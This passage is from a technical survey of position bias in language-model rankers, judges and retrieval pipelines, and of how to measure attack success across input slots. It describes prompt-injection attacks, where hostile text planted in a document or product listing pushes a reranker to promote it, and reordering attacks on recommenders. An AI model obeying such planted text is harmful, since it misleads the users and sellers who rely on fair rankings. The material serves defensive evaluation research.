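|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
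| System A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 35 | 32 | 50 | 20 |
| System B | 45 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 45 | 35 |

System B looks safer by the uniform mean and the worst slot, while System A looks safer by the weighted mean and the spread. The uniform mean suits a comparison of attacks or models that isn't tied to one deployment. A developer who wants to predict harm in a particular product needs the weighted mean.

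Noise makes the worst slot look worse than it is and exaggerates the spread between slots. If the true rate were 30% in all four slots and the tester used 100 different queries in each, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 9 points on average. To correct the worst slot's rate, the tester can pick the slot with half of the queries and measure its rate with the other half.

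In the pipeline study, Yin and colleagues propose that a good attack should work in several positions with a small average gap between them, but they don't say how small. In their swap test, the gap averaged over both stages and both groups of products is 13.4 points for CORE-Reason, 15.3 for CORE-Review, 16.7 for TAP and 19.3 for IOA. This supports their view that the two CORE attacks do best on this criterion. However, the gap is only informative alongside the mean, because an attack that hardly works in any position, such as SRP, can also have a small gap (2.9 points).

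### Swaps, rotations and Latin squares

In a swap, the tester runs the model on each query's list twice, exchanging the attacked document with the document in another slot before the second run. The average of the two results estimates the mean over those two slots, and the difference estimates the effect of the move. A swap gives no information about other slots, and the clean document that moves the other way may cause part of the difference. When the prompt contains only two documents, the two runs cover every possible order.

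Full rotation moves the first document to the end before each new run. Four documents take four runs:

ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC

Each document appears in every position once across the four orders, but its neighbours hardly change. B comes right after A in three of the orders and never right after C or D. If A is a strong competitor that makes the next document look worse, B has that disadvantage in three of its four positions.

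A Latin square is any set of orders in which each document visits each slot once, so full rotation is one example. A Williams square also balances the neighbours:

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB

In these four orders, each document comes right after each of the others exactly once. It also comes somewhere before each of the others in exactly two of the orders.

An even number of documents needs as many orders as there are documents, while an odd number generally needs twice as many. *Ptolemy* (2026), a study of three interfaces for data analysis, therefore used six orders, with two participants for each. *Argus* (2020) says that four conditions need 24 orders for complete balance but only four for a Latin square. It also says that a standard Latin square handles effects between adjacent trials, but plain rotation doesn't do that.

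*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams square with language models. Each prompt offered ten therapeutic frameworks in one of ten orders, and each order ran three times for each of fifteen case descriptions, for a total of 450 runs per model. *edibble* (2023) points to an existing function in the statistics language R that testers can use to construct the square.

Williams squares are designed for experiments in which one treatment affects the next. In a language model, a document can affect all the documents after it, not just the next one. A Williams square doesn't balance which documents appear two places apart, or combinations of three. It removes the main order effects, but ten orders are a tiny sample of the possible orders of ten documents.

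### Random orders

A random permutation gives every document the same chance of every slot and every neighbour. It works with any number of runs, but the attacked document may land in some slots more often than others. With 200 queries and ten slots, it would land in each slot about 20 times, with a standard deviation of about 4. A tester can avoid this imbalance by assigning exactly 20 randomly chosen queries to each slot and shuffling the other nine documents.

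| Design | Runs per query, 4 documents | Runs per query, 10 documents | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 2 | 2 | Other slots, the competitor's move |
| Full rotation | 4 | 10 | Neighbours |
| Williams square | 4 | 10 | Documents further apart |
| Random permutations | 1 or more | 1 or more | Chance imbalance |
| All orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Only run-to-run noise |

Balancing the input order doesn't help if the tester then uses the model's output to choose which document to attack. In their ranker study, Yin and colleagues balanced or shuffled the input orders but attacked only passages the model had not chosen in the clean run. If a model always picks the first of two equally relevant passages, the rejected passage is in slot 2 in both orders, so the attack never runs in slot 1.

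The same problem can occur in sets of four, because a passage in a favoured slot is less likely to lose the clean run. The published averages may therefore give extra weight to disfavoured slots. Shuffling the list again after choosing the target would fix this.

### Judging in both orders

Many researchers use language models as judges that compare two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges favoured the first answer. The remedy that came out of that work, described in the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), is to call the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. If a win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, the recorded result equals the average over the two orders, as long as neither verdict is a tie.

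*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) uses scores instead of verdicts. The judge writes an explanation before it scores the answers, and the tester collects several scores for each answer in each position.

The effect of answer order varies by judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. Reversing the order gave an inconsistent verdict for 76.2% of pairs with Llama3-8B, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 25.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These rates include random changes as well as position bias.

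In *BayesJudge* (2026), all three judges favoured the second answer, whereas most of the 2023 judges favoured the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *DIAL* (2026) cites earlier work in which order sensitivity also varied with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so a correction estimated on one judge and task may not suit another.

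*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures position bias in a judge that gives scores by the mean absolute difference and the mean squared difference between its scores in the two orders. If reversing the order changes ten scores by 0.1 each, the mean absolute difference is 0.1 and the mean squared difference is 0.01. If it changes only one of the ten scores, by 1, the mean absolute difference is still 0.1, but the mean squared difference rises to 0.1, because squaring gives more weight to rare, large changes. In that study, removing the judge's written reasoning always lowered the squared difference, even when it raised the absolute difference.

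A comparison of two systems over many answers needs only a fair average, and judging each pair in both orders removes a constant preference for one position from that average. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects that judging twice doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable. This is true of individual verdicts, since a tie caused by position bias doesn't show which answer is better.

### When the average hides the bias

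Averaging over swapped option labels can make a model that ignores the options' content look balanced. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the labels swapped in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with each labelling, so it chose each option half the time, as an undecided model might.

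Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model gives the same majority letter under both labellings. Opus did so on 11 of 18 dilemmas (61%). The baseline for comparison is about 34%, the share expected from a model that chose letters by tossing a coin, or half if exact ties weren't excluded. Opus's share fell to 39% when they used the developer's API instead of a subscription client, and to 22% when they also turned on reasoning. An attack test could similarly report the share of queries on which the model chose the same slot whichever document was in it.

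Swapping the order can also leave other preferences in the result. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two notes that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". One note had an older label and the other a newer one. Fitch swapped both the order of the notes and which word had the newer label, which made four runs.

Let e₁ to e₄ be the model's preference for "Waterfall" in those runs, measured as the logarithm of the odds. "Waterfall" is newer in the first two runs and older in the last two, and it comes last in runs 1 and 4. The effect of coming last is

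(e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

In an invented example, the model prefers "Waterfall" by 1.0, the newer label by 0.8 and the first note by 0.5. The four results are 1.3, 2.3, 0.7 and −0.3, and the formula gives −0.5, the correct effect of coming last. The first two results alone average 1.8, which doesn't separate the effect of the word from that of the label. An attack test could use the same crossed design by putting the hostile text in each of two products in turn and testing each version in both orders.

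### Random positions in a shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had a model choose one product to buy from a mock online shop page, which showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional labels.

The estimates come from a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score based on its features and position and converts the scores into choice probabilities. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over an unmoved product by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the last two. The analysis assumes that each column has the same effect in both rows, so it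 could miss a preference for one corner.

An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its position bias from the bottom row to the top. A position effect measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting one product's description. They ran 200 shuffled pages per category before the edit and reused the same shuffles after it, so position couldn't favour either version. The edited product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

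### Pairing and clustering by query

Reusing the shuffles makes this a paired comparison. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating the difference for each question first and then the standard error of those differences:

SE = √(variance of the differences / number of questions)

Testing the same queries in both slots removes the noise that the slots share. A query on which every attack succeeds adds nothing to the difference between the slots, but it would add noise if each slot were tested on a separate sample of queries.

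Pairing doesn't make repeated runs of the same query independent. If a tester runs 200 queries in ten slots each, the 2,000 results form 200 clusters. Treating them as 2,000 separate cases usually makes the standard error of the mean too small. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error about three times as large. When every query has the same number of runs, the tester can average each query's results and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

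The right way to cluster standard errors depends on which cases the result is meant to cover. Allouah and colleagues report a 5.6-point gain with GPT-4.1, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The edit added 21.8 points for a mousepad and 16.3 for an office lamp, so if the average weights the eight categories equally, the other six gained only about 1.2 points on average. The standard error across categories would then be at least 3.0 points, and a 95% interval would include zero. The edits raised average sales of these eight products, but that is weak evidence about other products.

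*evalci* (2026) provides software for paired and clustered comparisons. Another option is to resample whole questions with all their variants, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, where any apparent effect must be noise.

### One slot per query, or all of them?

Suppose a tester can make T model calls and tests each of n queries in m randomly chosen slots, so T = nm. Let v be the variance of a single result, and c the covariance between results for the same query in two different slots. The covariance is usually positive, because an attack that succeeds on a query in one slot is more likely to succeed on it in another.

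The sum of the m results for one query has variance mv + m(m − 1)c. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that query's average, and dividing by n gives the variance of the overall mean:

Var = [v + (m − 1)c] / (nm) = [v + (m − 1)c] / T

Since T is fixed, only the term (m − 1)c depends on m, the number of slots per query. This term is zero when m is 1 and grows with every extra slot, so testing one random slot per query gives the most precise mean. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for the number of responses to collect per prompt.

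The opposite holds for the difference between two slots. Testing the same query in both slots gives a variance of 2(v − c), while using different queries gives 2v. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for 2,000 calls and ten slots, assuming a success rate of about 30%, with v = 0.21 and c = 0.12.

| Design | Queries | Error of the mean | Error of the difference between two slots |
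|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per query | 2,000 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Swap of two slots | 1,000 | 1.3, for those two slots only | 1.3 |
| All ten slots | 200 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Testing each query in only one slot would take about 330 calls to estimate the mean as precisely as the full rotation does with 2,000. But it can't show how many queries change their result with the slot, because it never tests a query twice. That requires at least two slots per query, and some repeats in the same slot to measure run-to-run noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly separates an item's difficulty, its sensitivity to the prompt, and variation between identical runs.

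If c is negative, the rule for the mean reverses. For example, if a model always picks slot 1, every query has exactly one success in a full rotation, so one query gives the exact mean. Assigning equal numbers of queries to each slot also gives the exact mean in this case, with one call per query.

The rule also assumes that new queries are plentiful and free. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a coding test with only 164 questions. A paired comparison on this test can detect a difference of about 8 points between two models. With no more questions to add, averaging repeated answers helps by lowering the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

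*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same order of priorities on MMLU exam questions. A plan based on a small pilot used its calls on new questions first and then, once those ran out, on other wordings of the prompt. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of this plan. At large budgets, the plan's error was about half that of using every question with a single wording.

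In attack tests, a new query can cost much more than a new slot. The gradient-based attacks in the pipeline study took roughly 18 to 40 minutes of computing per query on one high-end graphics processor. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives the best number of slots:

m = √[(v − c)/c × (cost of preparing a query / cost of one call)]

If preparing an attack takes 40 minutes and a call takes ten seconds, the ratio of preparation time to call time is 240. With the variances above, m is then 13, so the tester should use all ten available slots. If preparing a query takes no longer than a call, m is below 1 and one slot is enough.

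*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that the best design lies between using many items and using many repeats. This finding is for a measure that requires repeated calls for every combination of prompt and order.

A tester with a fixed set of queries can also give more runs to the ones whose results vary most. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring capabilities, proposes first running every question a few times to estimate its variability, then dividing the remaining runs in proportion to those estimates. With only two initial runs, though, many queries would give the same result twice by chance, so their estimated variability would be zero and they would get no more runs.

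### How many queries does a claim need?

Miller's sample-size formula can be applied to slots. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, the number of queries is

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) / d²

With the same invented variances, the paired variance is 2 × (0.21 − 0.12) = 0.18. Detecting a 5-point difference between two slots then takes about 565 queries. The swap test in the pipeline study had 400 cases per row, which is enough to detect differences of about 6 points under these assumptions.

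Fitch uses an equivalence test to check whether position is harmless, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that it is. The tester chooses the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. Fitch's limit was 0.15 on the log-odds scale, and none of the ten prompt conditions passed. In eight, the interval lay entirely beyond the limit, and the other two were inconclusive. In the invented example, showing that a gap is smaller than 3 points would take about 1,700 queries, even if the true gap were zero.

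### Objections to averaging

The most serious objection to averaging is that it hides the slots where an attack does the most damage. System B has a uniform mean of 20% but a rate of 45% in slot 1. If an attacker can get a page to the top of the search results, the mean understates the risk. This is a reason to publish the rate for every slot, which a balanced design already provides.

Averaging over two stages can also cancel real effects. In the swap test, the reranker and the generator responded in opposite ways to a later slot, so the average change for CORE-Review with products from sixth place is only 2.6 points. Testers should report the stages separately, then run the complete pipeline to measure the combined effect. They should do that run without changing the reranker's output order, because the order is part of how the attack works.

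Uniform weights may also include slots that never occur in use, such as slots 6 to 10 for the generator in the pipeline study. A tester can record how often attacked documents enter at each slot in end-to-end runs and use those shares as weights. This works only if the documents that reach slot 1 respond to position like the documents in the randomised test. The documents that reach slot 1 may be more relevant or have stronger hostile text. If so, the success rate from the end-to-end run is the better estimate of harm.

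Averaging over slots doesn't account for differences between prompts. Fitch's model favoured the first note in all ten prompt conditions, but moving a note from second to first place multiplied the odds of its answer by 1.4 in one condition and by 5.9 in another. More queries can't remove an error that comes from using a single prompt or judge. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small.

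### A reporting procedure

1. Before the test, state which average or spread is the main result, at which stage, and what counts as a success. If the aim is to show that position doesn't matter, fix the largest acceptable gap as well.
2. Choose the attacked documents before assigning their slots. If the choice depends on a clean run, shuffle the list again afterwards.
3. Run a pilot of perhaps 50 queries in several slots to estimate v and c. Use them to set the number of queries and of slots per query.
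4. For the mean, assign equal numbers of queries to each slot at random and shuffle the other documents. Save the orders and reuse them for every attack, model and defence.
5. For the spread, run a random subset of the queries in every slot, using a Williams square if neighbours may matter. Repeat some runs without any change to measure noise.
6. Run the unattacked document in the same slots, so that the preference for a slot isn't mistaken for an effect of the hostile text.
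7. Calculate averages and differences within each query first, and take confidence intervals from whole queries.
8. Publish the rate and the number of valid outputs for every slot, along with the mean, the worst slot and the share of queries whose result changed. Give the model version, the prompt and the number of documents.

An invented example of such a result is: "The attack succeeded on 31% of 2,000 queries (95% interval 29–33%), with the attacked document placed at random in one of ten slots. On 200 queries tested with the document in each slot in turn, the success rate ranged from 22% in slot 3 to 41% in slot 10."

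## Can a model be made indifferent to input order?

Telling a model to ignore the order of its candidates has almost no effect. *Ranked by Position* tested five such instructions on its film recommender, including a set of rules and a request to reason step by step. It assumed an attacker who can reorder the candidates but can't change their text. The attacker tried 50 random orders for each irrelevant film and succeeded if the film's average rank was outside the top five but at least one order put it in the top five. The success rate was 12.0% with the original prompt and between 12.0% and 13.0% with the five instructions.

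Other remedies reduce the effect of order. Some run the model on several orders and combine the results, while others change its training or how it processes the candidates.

### Combining several orders

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed a method called permutation self-consistency. It shuffles the candidates, has the model rank them, and repeats this with new shuffles, 20 times in their experiments. It then returns the ranking σ that disagrees least with all the results R₁ to Rₘ:

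total disagreement = d(σ, R₁) + d(σ, R₂) + … + d(σ, Rₘ)

where d is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order.

One of their examples is the query "what are shrews?" with three passages. Passage 1 is about cats that hunt shrews, passage 2 explains what shrews are, and passage 3 describes how they find prey. The right order is 2, 3, 1. Suppose the model ranks three shuffled versions of the list and gives the orders 3, 1, 2; 2, 1, 3; and 2, 3, 1.

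| Possible ranking | Distance to 3, 1, 2 | Distance to 2, 1, 3 | Distance to 2, 3, 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The right ranking has the lowest total, although two of the three runs were wrong, because the two runs made different mistakes.

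With the top twenty passages from BM25, the method raised GPT-4's nDCG@10 (out of 100) from 60.9 to 64.9 on the 2019 web queries and from 57.8 to 62.5 on the 2020 queries. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and a model that is already less sensitive to order has less to gain. RankVicuna, whose training included shuffled lists, improved only slightly with BM25's candidates and did slightly worse with a stronger retriever's.

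The main drawback is cost. Twenty runs take twenty times as many calls as one, so a hundred passages would take 180 calls instead of nine with the sliding window described earlier. Tang and colleagues found that five runs gave about two-thirds of the improvement. The shuffled runs can go in parallel, so the extra delay may be small, but the user still pays for every call.

Combining rankings also ignores how close the candidates' scores were. In the boots example from the first section, the boot and the trail shoe each win in three of the six possible orders, so the method can't separate them. Averaging their scores would put the boot ahead, 0.75 to 0.71, but this requires a model that gives scores as well as a ranking.

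Tang and colleagues prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of runs grows, if each run puts some randomly chosen passages in the right order and the rest in random order. Under these assumptions, a run is more likely to be right than wrong about any pair. But if something in a passage misleads the model in most input orders, extra runs make the wrong result more likely.

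### Training against order effects

Training can reduce order sensitivity without adding model calls at the time of use. DebiasFirst, a method from Qiao and colleagues, changes both the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and the training lists.

To correct the loss, they first measured the bias of an existing reranker, FIRST. They gave it 30,000 shuffled lists of twenty passages and counted how often it moved a passage from each input slot to each output rank. The share of all passages that made a given move is its propensity, ω. With no position bias, each of the 20 × 20 possible moves would have a propensity of 1/400. During training, the error on a pair of passages i and j has the weight

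1 / [(i + j) × ωᵢ × ωⱼ]

where ωᵢ is the propensity of the move that would take passage i from its input slot to its correct rank. The factor i + j gives more weight to highly ranked passages. Suppose FIRST moves passages from slot 20 to rank 1 half as often as an unbiased model would. The propensity is then 1/800, and a training pair with such a passage counts twice as much. This is called inverse-propensity weighting.

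The other change, balanced augmentation, shuffles each training list, divides it into groups and rotates the groups to make more copies of the list. With four groups of five, for example, a passage in slot 2 of one copy appears in slots 7, 12 and 17 of the others. The model therefore sees relevant passages in all parts of the input.

The table gives average nDCG@10 on ten BEIR datasets. All four versions use the same base model.

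| Training | Retrieved order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffled lists | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Randomly shuffled lists | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Balanced augmentation only | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 |

FIRST, the baseline, scored 51.6 and 49.8. Ordinary random shuffling therefore accounts for 9.5 points of the improvement on shuffled input, and DebiasFirst adds another 2.2.

When Qiao and colleagues moved the relevant passage through all twenty slots, DebiasFirst's performance stayed nearly level, unlike that of the other rerankers. But DebiasFirst did worse than RankZephyr in the first three slots, and worse than FIRST and ListT5 in the first four. A good retriever often puts the relevant passage in these slots, so debiasing could hurt results when the retriever is already strong. With the retriever SPLADE++, DebiasFirst scored 43.9 on MS MARCO, compared with 45.1 for FIRST.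 Across all ten datasets, though, DebiasFirst was ahead with that retriever, by 53.3 to 52.7.

DebiasFirst still depends somewhat on input order, since combining several shuffled runs improved its results. A fully invariant model would give the same ranking every time, so combining runs would not change the result. Qiao and colleagues tested only windows of twenty passages, so the method may work less well on longer lists.

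Another approach is to penalise the model during training whenever its scores change with the order. Frohmann and colleagues call their version order-consistency fine-tuning. It scores the same candidates in two orders and minimises

(score in the first order − target score)² + λ × variance of the scores across orders

averaged over the candidates, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a passage scores 0.6 in one order and 0.8 in the other, the variance is 0.01. Giving every passage the same score would reduce the variance to zero but make the ranking useless, so the first term is needed to keep the scores tied to relevance.

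With a fixed cutoff, one run of the trained model selected a more consistent set of passages than the average of ten runs of the untrained model. When a separate model answered questions from the top-ranked passages, its answer still differed between two orders 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% for three other training methods that take order into account. Frohmann and colleagues say their method weakens order dependence but doesn't remove it.

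For generators, information-intensive training is similar to balanced augmentation. Developers build long inputs from many short pieces of text, put the piece that answers a question at a random place, and train the model to answer the question. Some questions need facts from several pieces. The answer may be anywhere in the input, so a model that uses only the beginning and end will often miss it.

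This training encourages a generator to use evidence from the whole input, but it doesn't directly penalise the generator for changing its answer when the passages move. Other training against position bias left large differences between slots in the error test by Zhang and colleagues.

### Encoding candidates separately

InvariRank, the recommender that Bito and colleagues present in *One Pass, Any Order*, stops a candidate's score from depending on earlier candidates or on its own position. A mask lets each candidate draw only on itself and on the shared context, which contains the instructions and the user's history. All candidates also start from the same position number. If the shared context takes up 300 tokens, every candidate starts at position 301, wherever it stands in the list. The score of candidate i is then

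sᵢ = g(H, cᵢ)

where H is the shared context and cᵢ the candidate's text. No other candidate appears in the formula, so reordering them can't change the score.

The table compares InvariRank with an otherwise similar model that has ordinary attention and position numbers. Both use Llama-3.2-3B. τ measures how well the rankings agree when the candidates are shuffled.

| Model | Films, nDCG@10 | Films, τ | Books, nDCG@10 | Books, τ |
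|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.886 | 0.411 | 0.776 |
| InvariRank | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.387 | 0.983 |

InvariRank should have a τ of exactly 1 according to its formula. Rounding errors could explain the small gap between that and the measured value, since they can reverse the order of two candidates with almost equal scores.

Most of the stability comes from the mask. With the mask alone, τ was 0.919 on films, compared with 0.539 for shared position numbers alone. With only shared numbers, the model can still use information about earlier candidates when it processes a later one, so a candidate's score can still depend on the order.

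InvariRank is close to pointwise ranking because it scores each candidate without reference to the others. Unlike pointwise ranking, it handles all the candidates in one call and learns from a loss that compares their scores. Scoring candidates separately may explain the lower nDCG@10. Comparing two similar books could help a model choose between them, but InvariRank can't do this when it scores them.

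*Set-Encoder* (2024) describes a way to keep some comparison between passages. The model processes the passages in parallel, each with its own position numbers. Each passage also has a special token that collects information about its content, and the other passages can attend to that token. This lets the passages exchange information without encoding their order in the list. *Set-LLM* (2025) makes ordinary language models order-invariant by adapting their attention mask and position encoding, so the same property may be possible in generators.

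SCaLR, the method in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, is a less strict design. It encodes each candidate separately, with the same position numbers for all, and then adds the candidates' labels at the end of the input. Each label can attend to every candidate but not to the other labels, and the model turns the label's final vector into a score. This main score can therefore take the other candidates into account. A second score uses only the candidate's own encoding, and training uses it to make the main scores comparable across groups of candidates.

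Reversing or shuffling the candidates changed SCaLR's nDCG@10 by at most 1.0 points on four BEIR datasets. On SciFact, for example, it fell from 76.7 in the retrieved order to 75.7 in random order. This small effect shows that separate encoding alone doesn't guarantee invariance. The labels still come in some order at the end of the input. SCaLR also divides long lists into several inputs, so shuffling can change which candidates it compares.

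Ranking by the second score alone would avoid both problems, since that score doesn't depend on the other candidates. It would also lower average quality across ten BEIR datasets from 56.8 to 55.3.

### What does a guarantee cost?

InvariRank, Set-Encoder, Set-LLM and pointwise ranking are order-invariant by design, apart from rounding errors. Permutation self-consistency would be fully order-invariant only if it covered every possible order, which is impractical for all but the shortest lists. DebiasFirst, the consistency penalty and SCaLR reduce sensitivity to order but don't guarantee invariance on a new list.

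*Ranked by Position* used the reordering attack from the start of this section to compare both kinds of remedy. Its consistency penalty resembles the one Frohmann and colleagues used, and its invariant model follows InvariRank. "Promoted" is the share of irrelevant items that the attacker could move into the top five.

| Method | Films, nDCG@10 | Films, promoted | Books, nDCG@10 | Books, promoted |
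|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.829 | 12.0% | 0.618 | 48.0% |
| Consistency penalty | 0.777 | 0.7% | 0.552 | 6.7% |
| Invariant design | 0.784 | 0.0% | 0.510 | 0.0% |

On films, the invariant design was better on both measures. On books, it stopped the attack completely but lost 0.108 in nDCG@10, compared with 0.066 for the penalty. Bito and colleagues found a loss of only 0.024 on books with the same base model. The two studies built their candidate lists differently, so the loss from guaranteeing order invariance may depend heavily on the data.

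Training on shuffled lists hardly reduced this attack's success, although it helped a lot in the tests by Qiao and colleagues. On films, the attacker still succeeded for 11.7% of the targets. One reason may be that the relevant items in this study were already in random slots, so the ordinary training lists didn't teach the model to favour any position. The two studies also measure different things. The attacker needs only one favourable order out of 50, and a model can do well on average across shuffled lists and still rank some items high in a few orders.

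A developer could also satisfy the definition of order invariance with much less work by sorting the candidates by title before every call. The model would then get the same prompt whatever order the candidates arrive in, but it would still favour some slots, and a seller could choose a title that sorts into one of them. As Frohmann and colleagues point out, fixing the order only selects one of the model's order-dependent outputs. Robustness requires the model itself to be insensitive to the slot.

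An order-invariant reranker also doesn't correct any position bias in the generator, which may give more weight to some positions in the reranked list. Hostile text ranked first still gains whatever advantage the generator gives to that position.

### Why order invariance doesn't stop hostile text

There is little direct evidence on whether remedies for position bias help against hostile text. The evaluations of permutation self-consistency, DebiasFirst, SCaLR and InvariRank used candidates without hostile text. *Ranked by Position* tested an attack, but its attacker could change only the order of the candidates. The ranker study by Yin and colleagues tested hostile text but left out pointwise ranking, the simplest order-invariant method, because the study's attacks target comparisons between documents.

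An order-invariant model may still be vulnerable to hostile text planted in a document. Order invariance means only that the result stays the same when the same documents are reordered. Hostile text changes one of the documents, and the definition doesn't limit how much that can change the result. For example, a reranker that always obeyed a planted instruction to put its document first would be order-invariant, because it would obey in every order.

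Removing position bias can make an attack more reliable, because an attack on an order-invariant reranker either works for every order of a given list or fails for every order. In the boots example, the slot bonuses let the trail shoe win in three of the six orders without any attack. Hostile text that adds 0.10 to its score raises this to five of six. Without the slot bonuses, the trail shoe loses in every order before the attack, with a score of 0.66 against 0.70, and wins in every order after it, with 0.76 against 0.70. If the text added only 0.03, the attack would fail in every order.

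Taking a majority vote over several input orders weakens attacks that depend on a favorable position, but strengthens those that succeed in most orders. Suppose hostile text puts its document above a competitor in 70% of random orders for one query. A majority vote over five independent orders would put it ahead about 84% of the time. If the text succeeded in only 30% of orders, the vote would reduce this to about 16%.

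In the ranker study, one attack on Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in almost every pairwise case, so voting over both input orders would be unlikely to stop it.

Training against position bias might move the risk of attack from one slot to another. DebiasFirst teaches a model to promote relevant passages from late slots more often. If it also makes the model respond more strongly to hostile text in those slots, attacks placed there could succeed more often. Tests on ordinary passages cannot show whether this happens.

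Order invariance and resistance to hostile text can occur separately. Tamber and Lin tested pointwise rerankers, which are order-invariant, and could still manipulate them by adding text. The Flan-T5 models in the ranker study resisted most hostile instructions, although their design doesn't guarantee order invariance. In *Ranked by Position*, the reordering attacker still promoted 5.7% of irrelevant films when attacking a related T5 model.

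*Ranked by Position* also measured the effect of a harmless edit that added the user's favourite genre to an irrelevant film. The edit improved the film's rank by 0.33 places on average, while moving the film to a favourable input slot improved it by 1.86. The two effects hardly interacted, so removing the position effect would probably have left the gain from the edit about the same. This was a simple edit tested on one model, so optimised hostile text could behave differently.

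Some order-invariant designs may also offer protection by keeping candidates separate. InvariRank's mask prevents a hostile document from affecting how the model processes its competitors, so an instruction to rank them lower can't affect their scores. The hostile text can still change its own document's score. Set-Encoder and SCaLR let information pass between candidates, which might allow hostile text to affect the others too. These are predictions from the designs, not experimental results.

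Bito and colleagues' two fine-tuned models would make a good test because they have the same base model, training data and loss, but only one has the mask and shared position numbers. A researcher could add the same hostile text to the same items for both models, place those items in every slot, and compare how often the attack succeeds. Versions with only the mask or only the shared numbers would help show whether any protection came from isolating the candidates or from removing their positions.
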